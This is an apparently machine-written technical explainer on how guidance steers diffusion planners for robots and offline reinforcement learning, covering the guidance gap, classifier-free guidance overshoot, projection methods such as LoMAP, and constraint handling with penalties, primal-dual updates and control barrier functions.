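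The reward estimate can also be wrong, and it is least reliable where data are scarce. In the corridor, a reward network trained only on offsets below 0.5 metres, where the reward rises with the offset, may well predict a further rise beyond the wall. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such overestimation as a core difficulty of offline RL. Frans, Park and colleagues add in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) that following a network's gradient can act like an adversarial attack on it.

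Even with a correct reward, planners usually compute the guidance at noisy steps only approximately. *Diffusion Self-Weighted Guidance for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the correct score for a general weight. For the weight $\exp(\omega\mathcal{J})$ it is

$$\nabla \log \tilde p_i(\tau^i) = \nabla \log p_i(\tau^i) + \nabla \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\omega\,\mathcal{J}(\tau^0)) \,\big|\, \tau^i\big]$$

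The expectation is over all the clean plans $\tau^0$ that could have produced the noisy draft $\tau^i$. A return predictor trained with squared error, like Diffuser's, learns the average return of those plans instead, so its guidance is $\omega\nabla\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{J}(\tau^0) \mid \tau^i]$. Some papers call the difference the guidance gap.

In the corridor example, the two formulas agree exactly when the data are normally distributed, but differ when the data stop at the wall. Correct guidance changes the estimate of the final offset to a reweighted average of offsets that all lie below 0.5 metres, so the estimate can't pass the wall. The approximation instead adds $\omega$ times the variance of the remaining uncertainty. If the draft implies an offset of 0.3 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1, the new estimate is $0.3 + 0.01\omega$, which passes the wall once $\omega$ exceeds 20.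 Later denoising steps may pull the draft back, but only if the network's score is accurate beyond the wall.

A planner can estimate the expectation by sampling many clean plans. On synthetic data, *On the Guidance of Flow Matching* (2025) reports that the output came closer to the correct distribution as the number of samples increased. McDonald and Bartlett (2026), in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, found an exact shortcut for binary data with a linear reward, where the denoiser for the tilted distribution is the ordinary denoiser applied to a shifted and rescaled input. Ordinary training does not cover such inputs, so McDonald and Bartlett had to change it to include them.

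Similar algebra applies to the corridor. With offsets scaled to a standard deviation of 1, correct guidance at $\omega = 25$ and $\bar\alpha_i = 0.25$ requires evaluating the network at a point 7.5 standard deviations beyond the current draft. Such a point would almost never occur in training.

Coarse denoising steps add a further error, because each guided step approximates the reward as linear. Suppose the reward is $-(x-c)^2$, which is highest at $c$. A step with variance $\sigma^2$ and guidance scale $\omega$ multiplies the gap $x - c$ by $1 - 2\omega\sigma^2$. At $\omega\sigma^2 = 0.5$, $x$ lands exactly on $c$, and above 1 it ends up farther from $c than it began. A planner that uses fewer denoising steps has a larger variance at each one, so a guidance scale that works with 100 steps may overshoot with 10.

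### Why classifier-free guidance extrapolates

Classifier-free guidance multiplies the difference between the labelled and unlabelled estimates by $\omega$, so a scale above 1 overshoots the labelled estimate the network learned. If the label changes a planned position by 10 centimetres, guidance at $\omega = 3$ changes it by 30, to a point that no training example supports. The robot model π0.7 uses scales of about 3.

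Classifier-free guidance tilts the noised distribution towards the label $y$. To sample from the tilted distribution $p(\tau)\,p(y \mid \tau)^\omega$, however, the sampler needs the score of that distribution with noise added after the tilting, and changing the order changes the result. The combined estimate is usually justified as the score of the tilted distribution, but this is true only for clean data.

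*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) solves one case exactly. The full data have mean zero and variance 2, and the labelled data have mean zero and variance 1. The tilted distribution then has variance $2/(\omega+1)$, which is 0.33 at a guidance scale of $\omega = 5$. At that scale, a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step produces a variance of 0.22, and one that adds none produces 0.06. Without guidance, the two samplers produce the same distribution. Flow-matching policies normally run without fresh noise, so the same guidance scale may affect them much more strongly than an ordinary diffusion policy.

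Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, studied two classes of data that don't overlap. An example would be paths that pass a post on the left and paths that pass it on the right. If the label is "right", every path on the right fits it perfectly, so the tilted distribution is the same at every scale above zero, but guided samples still move as the scale grows. Chidambaram and colleagues proved, for data on a line and a sampler without fresh noise, that a large scale drives nearly all samples to the outer edge of the labelled class, as far as possible from the other class. In the corridor, the robot would hug the right-hand wall, although the label only specifies passing the post on the right.

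On the way to that edge, the draft first swings out beyond the support, into regions where the network has seen few examples, and then returns. Chidambaram and colleagues constructed cases in which an arbitrarily small average error in the score prevents the return, and nearly all samples end up outside the support. The scale at which this happens hardly depends on the network's accuracy. It grows roughly like $\sqrt{\log\log(1/\epsilon)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the error, and reducing $\epsilon$ from a hundredth to a hundred-millionth multiplies that expression by only 1.4. The proof puts the errors where they do the most harm, so a real network may tolerate stronger guidance. As a rule of thumb, Chidambaram and colleagues suggest using the largest scale at which the draft doesn't swing out and return, which they tried on synthetic data and images.

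Even without such an error, a sampler can overshoot if the unlabelled estimate is crude. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) model the labelled data as several clusters and the unlabelled model as a single blurred one. They argue that this is closer to practice, because image models produce much worse pictures without a label. Under these assumptions, guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the overall centre by $\omega$, then shifts weight towards the one sample the model would generate from zero noise. For clusters at −3 and +3 with a standard deviation of 1, $\omega = 3$ puts the guided clusters near −8 and +8. They confirmed both effects in large image models, but not in planners.

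Zhan, Li and Sugiyama (2026), in *Understanding Guidance Scale in Diffusion Models from a Geometric Perspective*, conclude more favourably that a larger scale brings samples closer to the data manifold of the desired class. Their proof assumes that the manifold is flat and replaces the usual guidance with a simpler geometric term. It also concerns only distance to the manifold, and a plan on the manifold can still be unsafe. In the corridor, the manifold might consist of all smooth paths parallel to the centre line, including one offset by 0.7 metres that runs through the wall. The two results are compatible if strong guidance pulls plans onto the manifold while also pushing them along it, beyond the recorded paths.

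### Where a higher scale helped and where it hurt

Frans and colleagues ran an experiment close to the example of the post. They labelled an action 1 if a value function rated it at least as good as the average action in that state, and 0 otherwise. In theory, the tilted policy is then the same for every positive $\omega$. Yet in their tests on offline RL tasks, raising $\omega$ improved the returns until the policy diverged. Since the tilted distribution didn't change, the improvement came from extrapolation, not from sampling that distribution more faithfully. This makes it hard to dismiss extrapolation as a mere defect.

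Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the guidance scale affects a planner that generates a subgoal some steps ahead for a separate policy to reach. In the largest maze with a moving point, success rose from 11.0% at a scale of 1 to 43.4% with stronger guidance. The planner did best at a scale of about 3 on navigation tasks and 5 on manipulation tasks, and performance often fell at higher scales. Zhang and colleagues suggest that manipulation needs stronger guidance because few subgoals lead to success, while strong guidance in a maze rules out useful detours.

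In one comparison, guidance scales tuned for each task had higher success rates than a scale of 1 on all six tasks, including 92.0% versus 58.2% for a four-legged robot in a large maze and 62.6% versus 25.6% for rearranging objects in a scene. The advantage was less consistent when the training data contained only short sections of routes. Success rose from 0% to 35.2% for a simulated humanoid in a giant maze, but fell from 45.2% to 39.2% for the four-legged robot in a maze where teleporters send it to a random exit. That drop was about as large as the spread between training runs. It may have occurred because guidance steers plans toward subgoals that earlier robots reached by luck.

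*Diffusion Self-Weighted Guidance for Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested a wider range of guidance scales on a policy that generates actions. Its model learns each action together with a weight for how good the action is, and uses the gradient of the predicted weight as guidance. The weights vary little, so the method needs larger scales than classifier-free guidance.

| Guidance scale | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
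|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, walking and running | 63.8 | 72.0 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 68.8 |
| Average score, ant mazes | 24.6 | 37.9 | 69.6 | 68.0 | 67.3 | 61.8 | 57.8 |

Too little guidance hurt average performance more than too much. In the mazes, even a scale of 30 did much better on average than a scale of 1. But the best scale varied widely between tasks. It was 1 for one small maze and 30 for one dataset of a running robot, so an engineer who copies a scale from a similar task may end up far from the best one.

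Both papers attribute the decline at high scales to samples outside the data distribution. This explanation fits the theory, but neither paper counted such samples in its scale sweep. The scores are also a poor measure of safety, since a higher scale could raise the average return while making a rare, dangerous plan more common.

### Following a user's wishes without breaking the plan

In *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion policies only on successful demonstrations, then steered them towards what a user wanted without further training. The user could draw a path, click on a point or push the arm by hand. The researchers measured obedience to the user separately from failure.

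In the first test, Wang and colleagues used a policy that had learned from 4 million steps of collision-free movement in a maze. They gave it 100 sketched paths, some of which ran through walls, and generated 32 trajectories for each. Without steering, the trajectories had an average distance of 0.28 from the sketch, and 1% of them collided. Ordinary guidance, which adds the gradient of the distance at every denoising step, cut the average distance to 0.18 but raised collisions to 6%. Starting from a noisy copy of the sketch instead of pure noise cut the distance to 0.14, also with 6% collisions.

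The most successful method repeats the guided update four times at each noise level before moving to the next. It adds noise again after each of the first three updates, which lets the draft move towards a trajectory that is likely given both the policy and the user's sketch. Its trajectories came closest to the sketch, at a distance of 0.12, and collisions stayed at 1%. Bradley and Nakkiran's analysis helps explain why. They proved that classifier-free guidance with fresh noise is equivalent to a normal denoising step followed by a single corrective step towards a tilted distribution. One corrective step per noise level is too few to reach that distribution, but repeating it gets closer. The method needs several times as much computation, which matters on a robot that has to react quickly.

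The other two tests used a simulated arm that stacks blocks and a real arm in a toy kitchen. The kitchen policy had learned from 60 demonstrations of putting a bowl in a microwave and 60 of putting it in a sink. While the policy was running, the user tried to make it switch to a different action.

| Test | Steering method | Chose the intended action | Carried it out successfully, intended or not | Both |
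|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Pick the best of several unguided plans | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Blocks | Guidance in the first half of denoising | 83% | 84% | 67% |
| Blocks | Guidance throughout | 86% | 15% | 15% |
| Kitchen | None | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Kitchen | Weak guidance | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Kitchen | Guidance with repeated updates | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Kitchen | User pushes the arm | 89% | 37% | 30% |

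In the block task, guidance in the second half of denoising made the arm choose the intended block only slightly more often, and successful executions fell from 84% to 15%. The early steps determine which block the arm reaches for, while the later steps determine the details of the movement. Constant guidance bent the path towards the user's curved sketch, although every training example was straight. Diffuser's guidance is less prone to this problem because it weakens as the noise decreases.

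In the kitchen experiment, Wang and colleagues kept ordinary guidance weak because raising its scale produced incoherent movements without making the arm follow the guidance any better. Repeated updates let them use a scale twenty times as high and reduced the harm from steering, but successful executions still fell from 90% to 73%.

Picking the best of several unguided plans avoids extrapolation. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025) lists this method alongside the two kinds of guidance as a standard way to steer a planner. It does not alter the plans, which is consistent with the perfect execution rate with the blocks, but it fails when no sample does what the user wants. It also still favours extreme plans. In the corridor with normal data, a single unguided plan passes the wall 0.6% of the time, while the plan with the largest offset out of 50 passes it 27%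 of the time.

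## Can a guided plan be kept close to the data?

A planner can keep using guidance and correct each guided draft by moving it back towards recorded trajectories before the next denoising step. Lee and Choi (2025) proposed one such method, LoMAP, in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*. With LoMAP, fewer plans ran through walls and scores rose on every benchmark task they tried, though their explanation of why it works is less well supported than these results.

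### The guidance gap

Lee and Choi blame unrealistic plans mainly on the network that predicts returns. Recall that exact guidance follows the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\mathcal{J}} \mid \tau^i]$, with the guidance scale absorbed into $\mathcal{J}$, while a network trained with squared error supplies the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{J} \mid \tau^i]$. The exact form comes from adding noise to the tilted distribution and applying Bayes' rule:

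$$\tilde p_i(\tau^i) \;\propto\; \int q(\tau^i \mid \tau^0)\,p(\tau^0)\,e^{\mathcal{J}(\tau^0)}\,d\tau^0 \;=\; p_i(\tau^i)\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\mathcal{J}(\tau^0)} \mid \tau^i\big]$$

where $q$ describes the added noise. The guidance gap is the length of the difference between the two gradients:

$$\Delta(\tau^i) = \big\lVert \nabla \log \mathbb{E}[e^{\mathcal{J}} \mid \tau^i] - \nabla\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{J} \mid \tau^i] \big\rVert$$

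By Jensen's inequality, the average of $\mathcal{J}$ is never larger than the log of the average of $e^{\mathcal{J}}$, so the network underestimates the quantity used in exact guidance. But guidance uses only the gradient, and the inequality doesn't determine how the gradients compare. Suppose a draft could turn into one of two clean plans, with returns of 0 and 4, and the better one has probability $p$. The network learns $4p$, whose slope is always 4. The exact quantity is $\log(1 - p + p\,e^4)$, whose slope is 35 at $p = 0.01$ and 1.9 at $p = 0.5$. The network's guidance is therefore about nine times too weak when the better plan has a 1% chance and twice too strong when both plans are equally likely, although its value is too low in both cases.

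Lee and Choi also give a lower bound. If $\mathcal{J}$ is not constant, they state, there is a noisy trajectory $\tau^i$ for which

$$\Delta(\tau^i) \;\ge\; \frac{c\,\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}}$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the trajectory and $c > 0$ does not depend on $d$. They conclude that the problem gets worse with longer plans and more complex robots.

The bound gives little support for that conclusion. It applies to some trajectory chosen to make the gap large, which denoising might almost never produce, so it doesn't bound the gap for typical drafts. It also needs more conditions than Lee and Choi state. When the data are normally distributed and the reward is linear, as in the simplest corridor example, the gap is zero for every draft in any number of dimensions.

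The $\sqrt{d}$ in the proof comes from the typical length of a single noise vector, but the gap depends on a weighted average of many noise vectors, which largely cancel each other. If the clean plans are normally distributed, as the proof assumes, the length of this average can't exceed the standard deviation of the weights, whatever $d$ is. The gap can therefore grow like $\sqrt{d}$ only if the standard deviation of the weights, which depend on the returns, grows at least that fast. Lee and Choi do not show that it does, and they did not measure the gap in their experiments.

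### How LoMAP corrects a draft

LoMAP needs no further training, but it needs the recorded trajectories while the planner runs. After an ordinary guided step produces the draft $\tau^{i-1}$, LoMAP does the following.

1. Estimate the clean plan behind the draft: $\hat\tau^0 = \big(\tau^{i-1} - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{i-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(\tau^{i-1})\big)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{i-1}}$.
2. Find the $k$ recorded trajectories most similar to this estimate, with $k$ set to 5, 10 or 20. The measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two trajectories treated as long vectors.
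3. Add noise to these neighbours until they are as noisy as the draft.
4. Run principal component analysis on the noisy neighbours. This finds the directions in which they vary most, and LoMAP keeps enough of them, the columns of a matrix $U$, to cover 99% of the variance.
5. Replace the draft by its projection $UU^\top\tau^{i-1}$, which removes everything outside those directions.

The planner then overwrites the first state with the robot's true state and continues denoising. In the large maze, a plan has 1,536 numbers, six for each of 256 moments, and after the projection the draft can vary in at most 20 directions.

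This projection removes jagged or inconsistent motion, but a flat subspace extends far beyond the recordings that define it. In the corridor, two recorded paths at different offsets define a plane that contains every parallel path, including those inside the wall, so projection leaves those paths unchanged. Similarly, if the nearest recordings pass the post on both sides, their subspace also contains the path midway between them, which runs into the post.

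### Fewer wall crossings, but without reward guidance

Lee and Choi tested LoMAP on Diffuser in simulated mazes. They drew random start-goal pairs, generated several plans for each, and counted a pair as a failure if any of its plans crossed a wall. They also tested three other ways of steering the planner, including the repeated updates of Wang and colleagues. The table gives the share of failed pairs in the large maze.

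| Plans drawn for each pair | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 50% | 62% | 66% |
| With a penalty for positions near walls | 49% | 54% | 61% |
| With subgoals fixed by inpainting | 43% | 46% | 49% |
| With repeated updates | 42% | 44% | 47% |
| With LoMAP | 35% | 35% | 38% |

LoMAP's failure rate was 35% with 10 plans and hardly rose with 30. If every plan had the same chance of crossing a wall, it would have risen to 73%. The failures must therefore be concentrated in about a third of the pairs, where crossings are common. LoMAP seems to remove occasional errors but not systematic ones.

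The planner in this test received only a start and a goal. Lee and Choi's appendix lists guidance scales for the locomotion and ant-maze tasks but none for these mazes. In *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree*, Feng, Gu and colleagues (2024) state that Diffuser plans in these mazes without return guidance. Even without it, 5 of 64 plans crossed walls in one of their examples.

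These plans were made without return guidance, so a guidance gap cannot have caused the crossings. Possible causes include an imprecise score and the overwriting of the start and goal. The test shows that projection repairs bad plans, but it does not support Lee and Choi's claim that inaccurate guidance is the primary cause of bad plans.

The experiments with walking robots and ant mazes did use reward guidance. On nine datasets of simulated walking and running robots, LoMAP raised the average score from 77.5 to 82.8. The squared error between each planned next state and the one the true physics would produce also fell by 8% to 39%, which is direct evidence that the plans were more dynamically feasible.

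The largest gains came in mazes with a four-legged ant. Diffuser's average score rose from 13.3 to 34.2, and a hierarchical planner's rose from 55.3 to 86.7. The hierarchical planner's subgoals often lay beyond a wall, and LoMAP moved them to places the lower-level planner could reach. These gains are consistent with the guidance explanation, but projection may instead be repairing errors that also occur without guidance. Running each planner at several guidance scales, including zero, would distinguish these explanations.

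In the large maze without the ant, where Diffuser again plans without reward guidance, the score rose from 123.0 to 151.9. In the medium maze it rose from 121.5 to 131.0, but this gain is less certain because an earlier study measured 129.8 for unmodified Diffuser there.

### Other ways to reject or repair a plan

That earlier study, Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, uses the same add-noise-and-denoise test that later work applied to plans joined from segments. The average distance between a plan and its restored version is the restoration gap:

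$$\text{gap}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \tau - \text{restore}(\tau + \sigma\epsilon) \big\rVert$$

In the large maze, plans that crossed walls tended to have larger gaps than plans that did not. Computing the gap at every denoising step would be slow, so Lee and colleagues train a second network $\mathcal{G}$ to predict it and guide planning with $\nabla\mathcal{J} - \beta\nabla\mathcal{G}$, where $\beta$ weights the correction. This raised the score from 123.5 to 135.4 in the large maze and from 53.3 to 63.3 in block stacking with a robot arm.

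Guidance can exploit the new network just as it can exploit the return predictor. With a larger computing budget, the planner's performance fell as guidance found plans whose gap only appeared small. Lee and colleagues therefore penalize plans whose predicted gap depends heavily on a few transitions, which raised the large-maze score to 143.9. LoMAP scored higher, at 151.9, but Lee and Choi compare it only with the simpler version's 135.4.

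Lee and colleagues also prove that a threshold on the gap can separate feasible from infeasible plans with few errors. The proof assumes that the norm of the score is at least $4\sqrt{d}/\sigma$ larger on every infeasible plan than on every feasible one, which is already most of the separation that a detector would have to achieve.

Feng and colleagues leave the denoising process unchanged and combine the resulting plans. Their trajectory aggregation tree merges similar states from different plans, including earlier ones, into shared nodes. Each plan adds weight to the nodes it passes through, and the robot heads for the next node with the most weight. The score in the large maze rose from 123.0 to 133.4. The tree can also save time because it works with rougher plans. On a hopping robot, Diffuser scored 74.3 and took 1.68 seconds per action. With the tree, the score was 79.6 at 0.55 seconds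 per action, starting from the previous plan and using 6 denoising steps instead of 20.

Feng and colleagues bound the chance that the tree picks a bad state, assuming each plan independently supplies one with probability $\varepsilon < 0.5$. With 60 plans and $\varepsilon = 0.35$, their bound is 0.7%. But the wall-crossing test suggests that $\varepsilon$ varies greatly with the start and goal, and where it exceeds one half, voting makes a bad choice more likely. A bad state can also win with less than half the votes. If 60% of the plans are valid but split evenly among five routes, each route gets 12% of the votes, so the other 40% win if they all cut through the same wall.

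Ren, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Preserving Guidance*, restrict the direction of guidance. They measure how strongly the network's output changes with the observation $O$:

$$S_i(A^i) = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_i}{\bar\alpha_i}\,\left\lVert \frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(O, A^i, i)}{\partial O} \right\rVert^2$$

where $A^i$ is the noisy action chunk. High sensitivity serves as a warning that the draft may be in unfamiliar territory. If $u$ is the gradient of the guidance cost and $g$ the gradient of $S_i$, the method follows only the part of $u$ at right angles to $g$:

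$$u_\perp = u - \frac{u^\top g}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\,g$$

A small step along $u_\perp$ leaves the sensitivity almost unchanged. Finding $g$ exactly takes a lot of computation, so the method approximates it using the network's last layer. Ren and colleagues report that the method takes 62 milliseconds per decision with ten denoising steps, compared with 55 for NoMaD, an existing diffusion policy for navigation.

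In mazes with guidance away from obstacles, the method cut the collision rate from 0.071 to 0.016. The results in a driving simulator were mixed. Adding the method to NoMaD raised success from 51% to 60% and reduced collisions from 0.78 to 0.64 per run. Adding it to Ren and colleagues' own model raised success from 49% to 64%, but also raised collisions from 0.70 to 0.91. Collisions fell to 0.45 only when the robot also averaged several candidate actions, giving more weight to stable and typical ones. Because the average includes all the candidates, some that pass a post on the left and others that pass it on the right could still combine into a path that hits the post.

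Holding sensitivity constant is a loose substitute for keeping a plan close to the data. A plan of eight positions on a floor can change in 16 independent directions, and the rule blocks only one of them. If a draft starts with high sensitivity, the rule keeps it high. Ren and colleagues call the measure a practical proxy, not a guarantee of physical safety.

| Method | How it works | Large maze | Locomotion average |
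|---|---|---|---|
| LoMAP | Projects drafts onto a subspace of similar recordings | 123.0 to 151.9 | 77.5 to 82.8 |
| Restoration-gap guidance | Steers towards plans that survive added noise | 123.5 to 135.4 | 75.3 to 81.2 |
| The same, with the extra penalty | Also avoids exploiting the gap predictor | 123.5 to 143.9 | 75.3 to 81.6 |
| Trajectory aggregation tree | Follows the states that most plans share | 123.0 to 133.4 | 77.5 to 81.3 |

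Fisher-preserving guidance is missing from the table because Ren and colleagues used different mazes and measures.

### What closeness costs

LoMAP can't be used with a model whose training data is unavailable. At each step it corrects, it also has to search the data and run the network an extra time. Lee and Choi speed up the search by sorting the recordings into clusters and looking only in the closest ones. They also found that correcting only the middle and late denoising steps saves time and can improve results. One likely reason is that in the early steps the noisy neighbours differ mostly in their noise, so the subspace carries little information about the recordings.

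Keeping plans close to the data can also make them less varied. In Lee and Choi's maze examples, restoration-gap guidance removed many bad plans, but the remaining plans followed fewer routes. The restoration gap may contribute to this, because with as much noise as Lee and colleagues add, a valid plan along a rare route can be restored as a plan along a common one, which gives it a large gap. A vote also discards a good route that few plans take. LoMAP kept more variety in the same examples, but Lee and Choi acknowledge that it may limit new behaviour. They did not test it on benchmarks designed to require joining recorded trajectories.

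LoMAP could reject a valid new plan, such as Diffuser's V-shaped path. It compares whole trajectories, and if all the recordings are straight paths at constant speed, every combination of them is straight too. Projection would therefore flatten the V's corner, even if the robot could easily have turned there. The method could also accept the path inside the corridor wall.

Projection can also undo guidance meant for safety. If every recording runs down the middle of a hospital corridor and a bed now stands there, guidance may shift the plan to one side to avoid it, but projection moves the plan back towards the recordings, and so towards the bed. The search for neighbours also doesn't check whether a recording was safe. An operator could delete unsafe recordings from the searched data without retraining, but the network would still have learned from them.

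## Can a planner be made to obey constraints it was not trained on?

A planner that stays close to its training recordings may still send a robot into a bed left in the corridor after they were made, so the operator has to add the constraint of avoiding the bed after training. Several methods allow this. The weakest only make violations less likely, while the strongest guarantee that every planned state satisfies a given formula, but some of the resulting plans contain jumps or never reach the goal.

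### Combining labels from training

Decision Diffuser can handle a new combination of constraints by adding the guidance terms for their labels, if it was trained on each constraint separately. In the simplest example from Ajay and colleagues, some recorded paths end inside a large circle and others end outside a smaller circle with the same centre. With both labels, the planner generates paths that end in the ring between the circles. Adding the terms is correct only if the labels are independent given the trajectory. They are independent when the finished trajectory determines whether each constraint is met, but the planner adds the terms while the trajectory is still noisy, when the labels may not be independent.

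A harder test used a simulated robot arm and four blocks. Each of 10,000 demonstrations satisfied one constraint, such as "block A is higher than block B". Decision Diffuser satisfied a single constraint in 58.0% of stacking attempts and 62.7% of rearranging attempts, compared with 45.6% and 58.9% for Diffuser. Ajay and colleagues then asked for three blocks in a given order, a combination of two constraints that no demonstration had been labelled with. Combining constraints did not lower the success rates, which were 60.3% for stacking and 67.2% for rearranging, but about 40% of stacking attempts and a third of rearranging attempts still failed.

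Combining labels does not always make the planner satisfy them all at once. When Ajay and colleagues combined the labels for two gaits of a four-legged robot, the robot switched between them, spending about 60% of the time in one and 38% in the other. Switching is reasonable for gaits, but a robot that switched between obeying two safety rules would break each of them part of the time. The method also can't help with the bed, because there is no label for it.

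### Penalties and adjustable weights

A penalty needs no labels because the designer writes it directly, as a function that grows as a plan violates the constraint. Guidance moves the plan down the function's gradient, but the learned score pulls the plan back towards the training data at the same time.

In the corridor example, the robot's offset from the centre line has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2 metres. Suppose the bed requires an offset $x$ of at least 0.3 metres, and the penalty for smaller offsets is $\frac{w}{2}(0.3 - x)^2$. The likeliest offset is then

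$$x = 0.3\,\frac{w}{w + 25}$$

A weight $w$ of 25 gives a clearance of 15 centimetres, and a weight of 225 gives 27. No finite weight gives the full 30, and a very large one can make the denoising steps overshoot. The designer can start the penalty farther out, but the extra distance needed depends on how strongly the data favour paths closer to the bed.

Penalties work better on some tasks than on others. *DiRecT* (Giaretta, Li and Azizan, 2026) tested several methods on obstacles added after training. Penalty guidance kept a simulated robot arm clear of all obstacles in 88 of 100 runs, but kept a ball in a maze clear of them in only 4 of 100.

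Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, adjust the weight automatically. They look for the distribution of plans $q$ that stays as close as possible to the planner's own distribution $p$ while meeting the constraint on average:

$$\min_q\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}[g(\tau)] \le 0$$

Here $g$ is positive when a plan breaks the constraint, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far $q$ is from $p$. Their primal-dual method updates the plan and a weight $\lambda$ together at each denoising step:

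$$\tau^{i-1} = \tau^i + \tfrac{\beta_i}{2}\big(\nabla\log p(\tau^i) - \lambda\nabla g(\tau^i)\big) + \sqrt{\beta_i}\,z, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\, g(\tau^i)\big)$$

where $\beta_i$ and $\eta$ are step sizes and $z$ is fresh noise. The weight rises while the plan breaks the constraint and falls when the plan has room to spare.

A constraint on the average value of $g$ still allows individual plans to violate it. In the corridor, $g = 0.3 - x$, and each unit of $\lambda$ shifts the mean offset by 4 centimetres. At $\lambda = 7.5$ the mean is exactly 0.3 metres, so the constraint holds on average, but half of the plans still pass too close to the bed. Averaging only the violations, $\max(0, g)$, would rule out such plans. Because that function has a corner, Zhang and colleagues suggest the smooth substitute $g/(1+e^{-g})$. This substitute is negative for plans with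 room to spare, so they can still offset some violations by others. In practice, their analysis replaces the average with the value of $g$ for the current plan, so the weight responds to that plan's own violation.

A second version, the augmented Lagrangian method, adds a squared penalty whose weight grows during denoising. In a large maze with added elliptical obstacles, the total violation per plan fell from 12.4 for Diffuser to 0.069 with the primal-dual method and 0.033 with the augmented Lagrangian. The time per denoising step rose only from 2.2 milliseconds to 2.8 and 2.9, respectively. On a simulated robot hand with 30 action dimensions, both methods cut the rate of violations from 74% to 2.9%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee every sample meets the constraints.

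### Rejecting and projecting plans

A planner can check each finished plan against the constraint and discard those that fail, without changing the network or the denoising process. However, this may leave no plans. If 6% of plans are safe, 50 independent samples have about a 95% chance of including at least one safe plan. If only 0.1% are safe, a 95% chance takes about 3,000 samples. A new obstacle that blocks all the usual routes can easily make safe plans that rare.

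Projection repairs a plan instead of discarding it. It replaces the plan $z$ with the nearest one in the set $C$ of plans that meet the constraint:

$$\Pi_C(z) = \arg\min_{\tau \in C}\ \lVert \tau - z \rVert^2$$

Suppose a round table with a radius of 1 metre stands at $c = (2, 1)$, and a planned position, or waypoint, lies at $(2.03, 1.04)$. The waypoint is 0.03 metres to the right of the centre and 0.04 metres above it, so its distance from the centre is 0.05 metres. Dividing the displacement by that distance gives the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The nearest permitted point lies one radius away in that direction:

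$$(2, 1) + 1\cdot(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 1.8)$$

Now suppose the previous waypoint was at $(1.97, 1.04)$, 6 centimetres to the left. The same calculation sends it to $(1.4, 1.8)$. Both waypoints now satisfy the constraint because they are on the edge of the table, but they are 1.2 metres apart, and the straight line between them cuts through the table. Projection has therefore made the motion between them impossible.

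Projecting after every denoising step can let the network close such gaps. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, this method, which extends earlier work on projected diffusion, removed all violations from the plans in both mazes. It was fairly fast in the large maze, at about 8 milliseconds per step, but on a hopping robot each step took 0.93 seconds, compared with 0.0027 seconds for the primal-dual method.

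Zhang and colleagues also try to prove that repeated projection converges to a stationary point, where further updates no longer improve the plan. The proof sets the average product of the random noise and the resulting step to zero, even though the step depends partly on the noise. This gap doesn't affect whether a projected plan meets the constraint, which depends only on the last projection and on whether the solver finds a permitted plan.

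### Control barrier functions

Projection acts only once a waypoint has entered the obstacle. A control barrier function limits how fast the system may approach it. Engineers normally apply it to a robot whose state $x$ changes according to

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

where $u$ is the control input and $g(x)$ now describes the effect of that input. Let $b(x)$ be a differentiable function that is non-negative exactly on the safe states. It is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, some allowed input satisfies

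$$\nabla b(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) + \alpha(b(x)) \ \ge\ 0$$

The first term is the rate at which $b$ changes. The function $\alpha$ increases with $b$ and is zero at zero, so the inequality allows $b$ to fall quickly when the robot is far from danger and not at all at the boundary. If $b$ is the distance to a wall and $\alpha(b) = b$ per second, a robot 2 metres away may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and one 10 centimetres away at up to 10 centimetres per second. A robot that starts in a safe state and always satisfies the inequality stays safe, provided its inputs don't change too abruptly with the state.

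A safety filter uses this condition to correct another controller. At each moment, it replaces the proposed input with the closest one that satisfies the inequality. Finding this input is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance subject to linear constraints, and computers solve small ones quickly.

The guarantee disappears if a planner uses the inequality only as guidance. In *CoBL-Diffusion*, Mizuta and Leung (2024) turn violations of the barrier condition into a reward gradient. Their planner generates only control inputs and calculates the states from known dynamics, so the states always match the controls. They report a low rate of collisions with moving pedestrians, but the barrier term is a penalty, so the learned score can outweigh it.

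Planners use barriers along two different sequences. Constrained Diffusers can apply a discrete barrier condition between consecutive planned states:

$$b(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,b(s_t)$$

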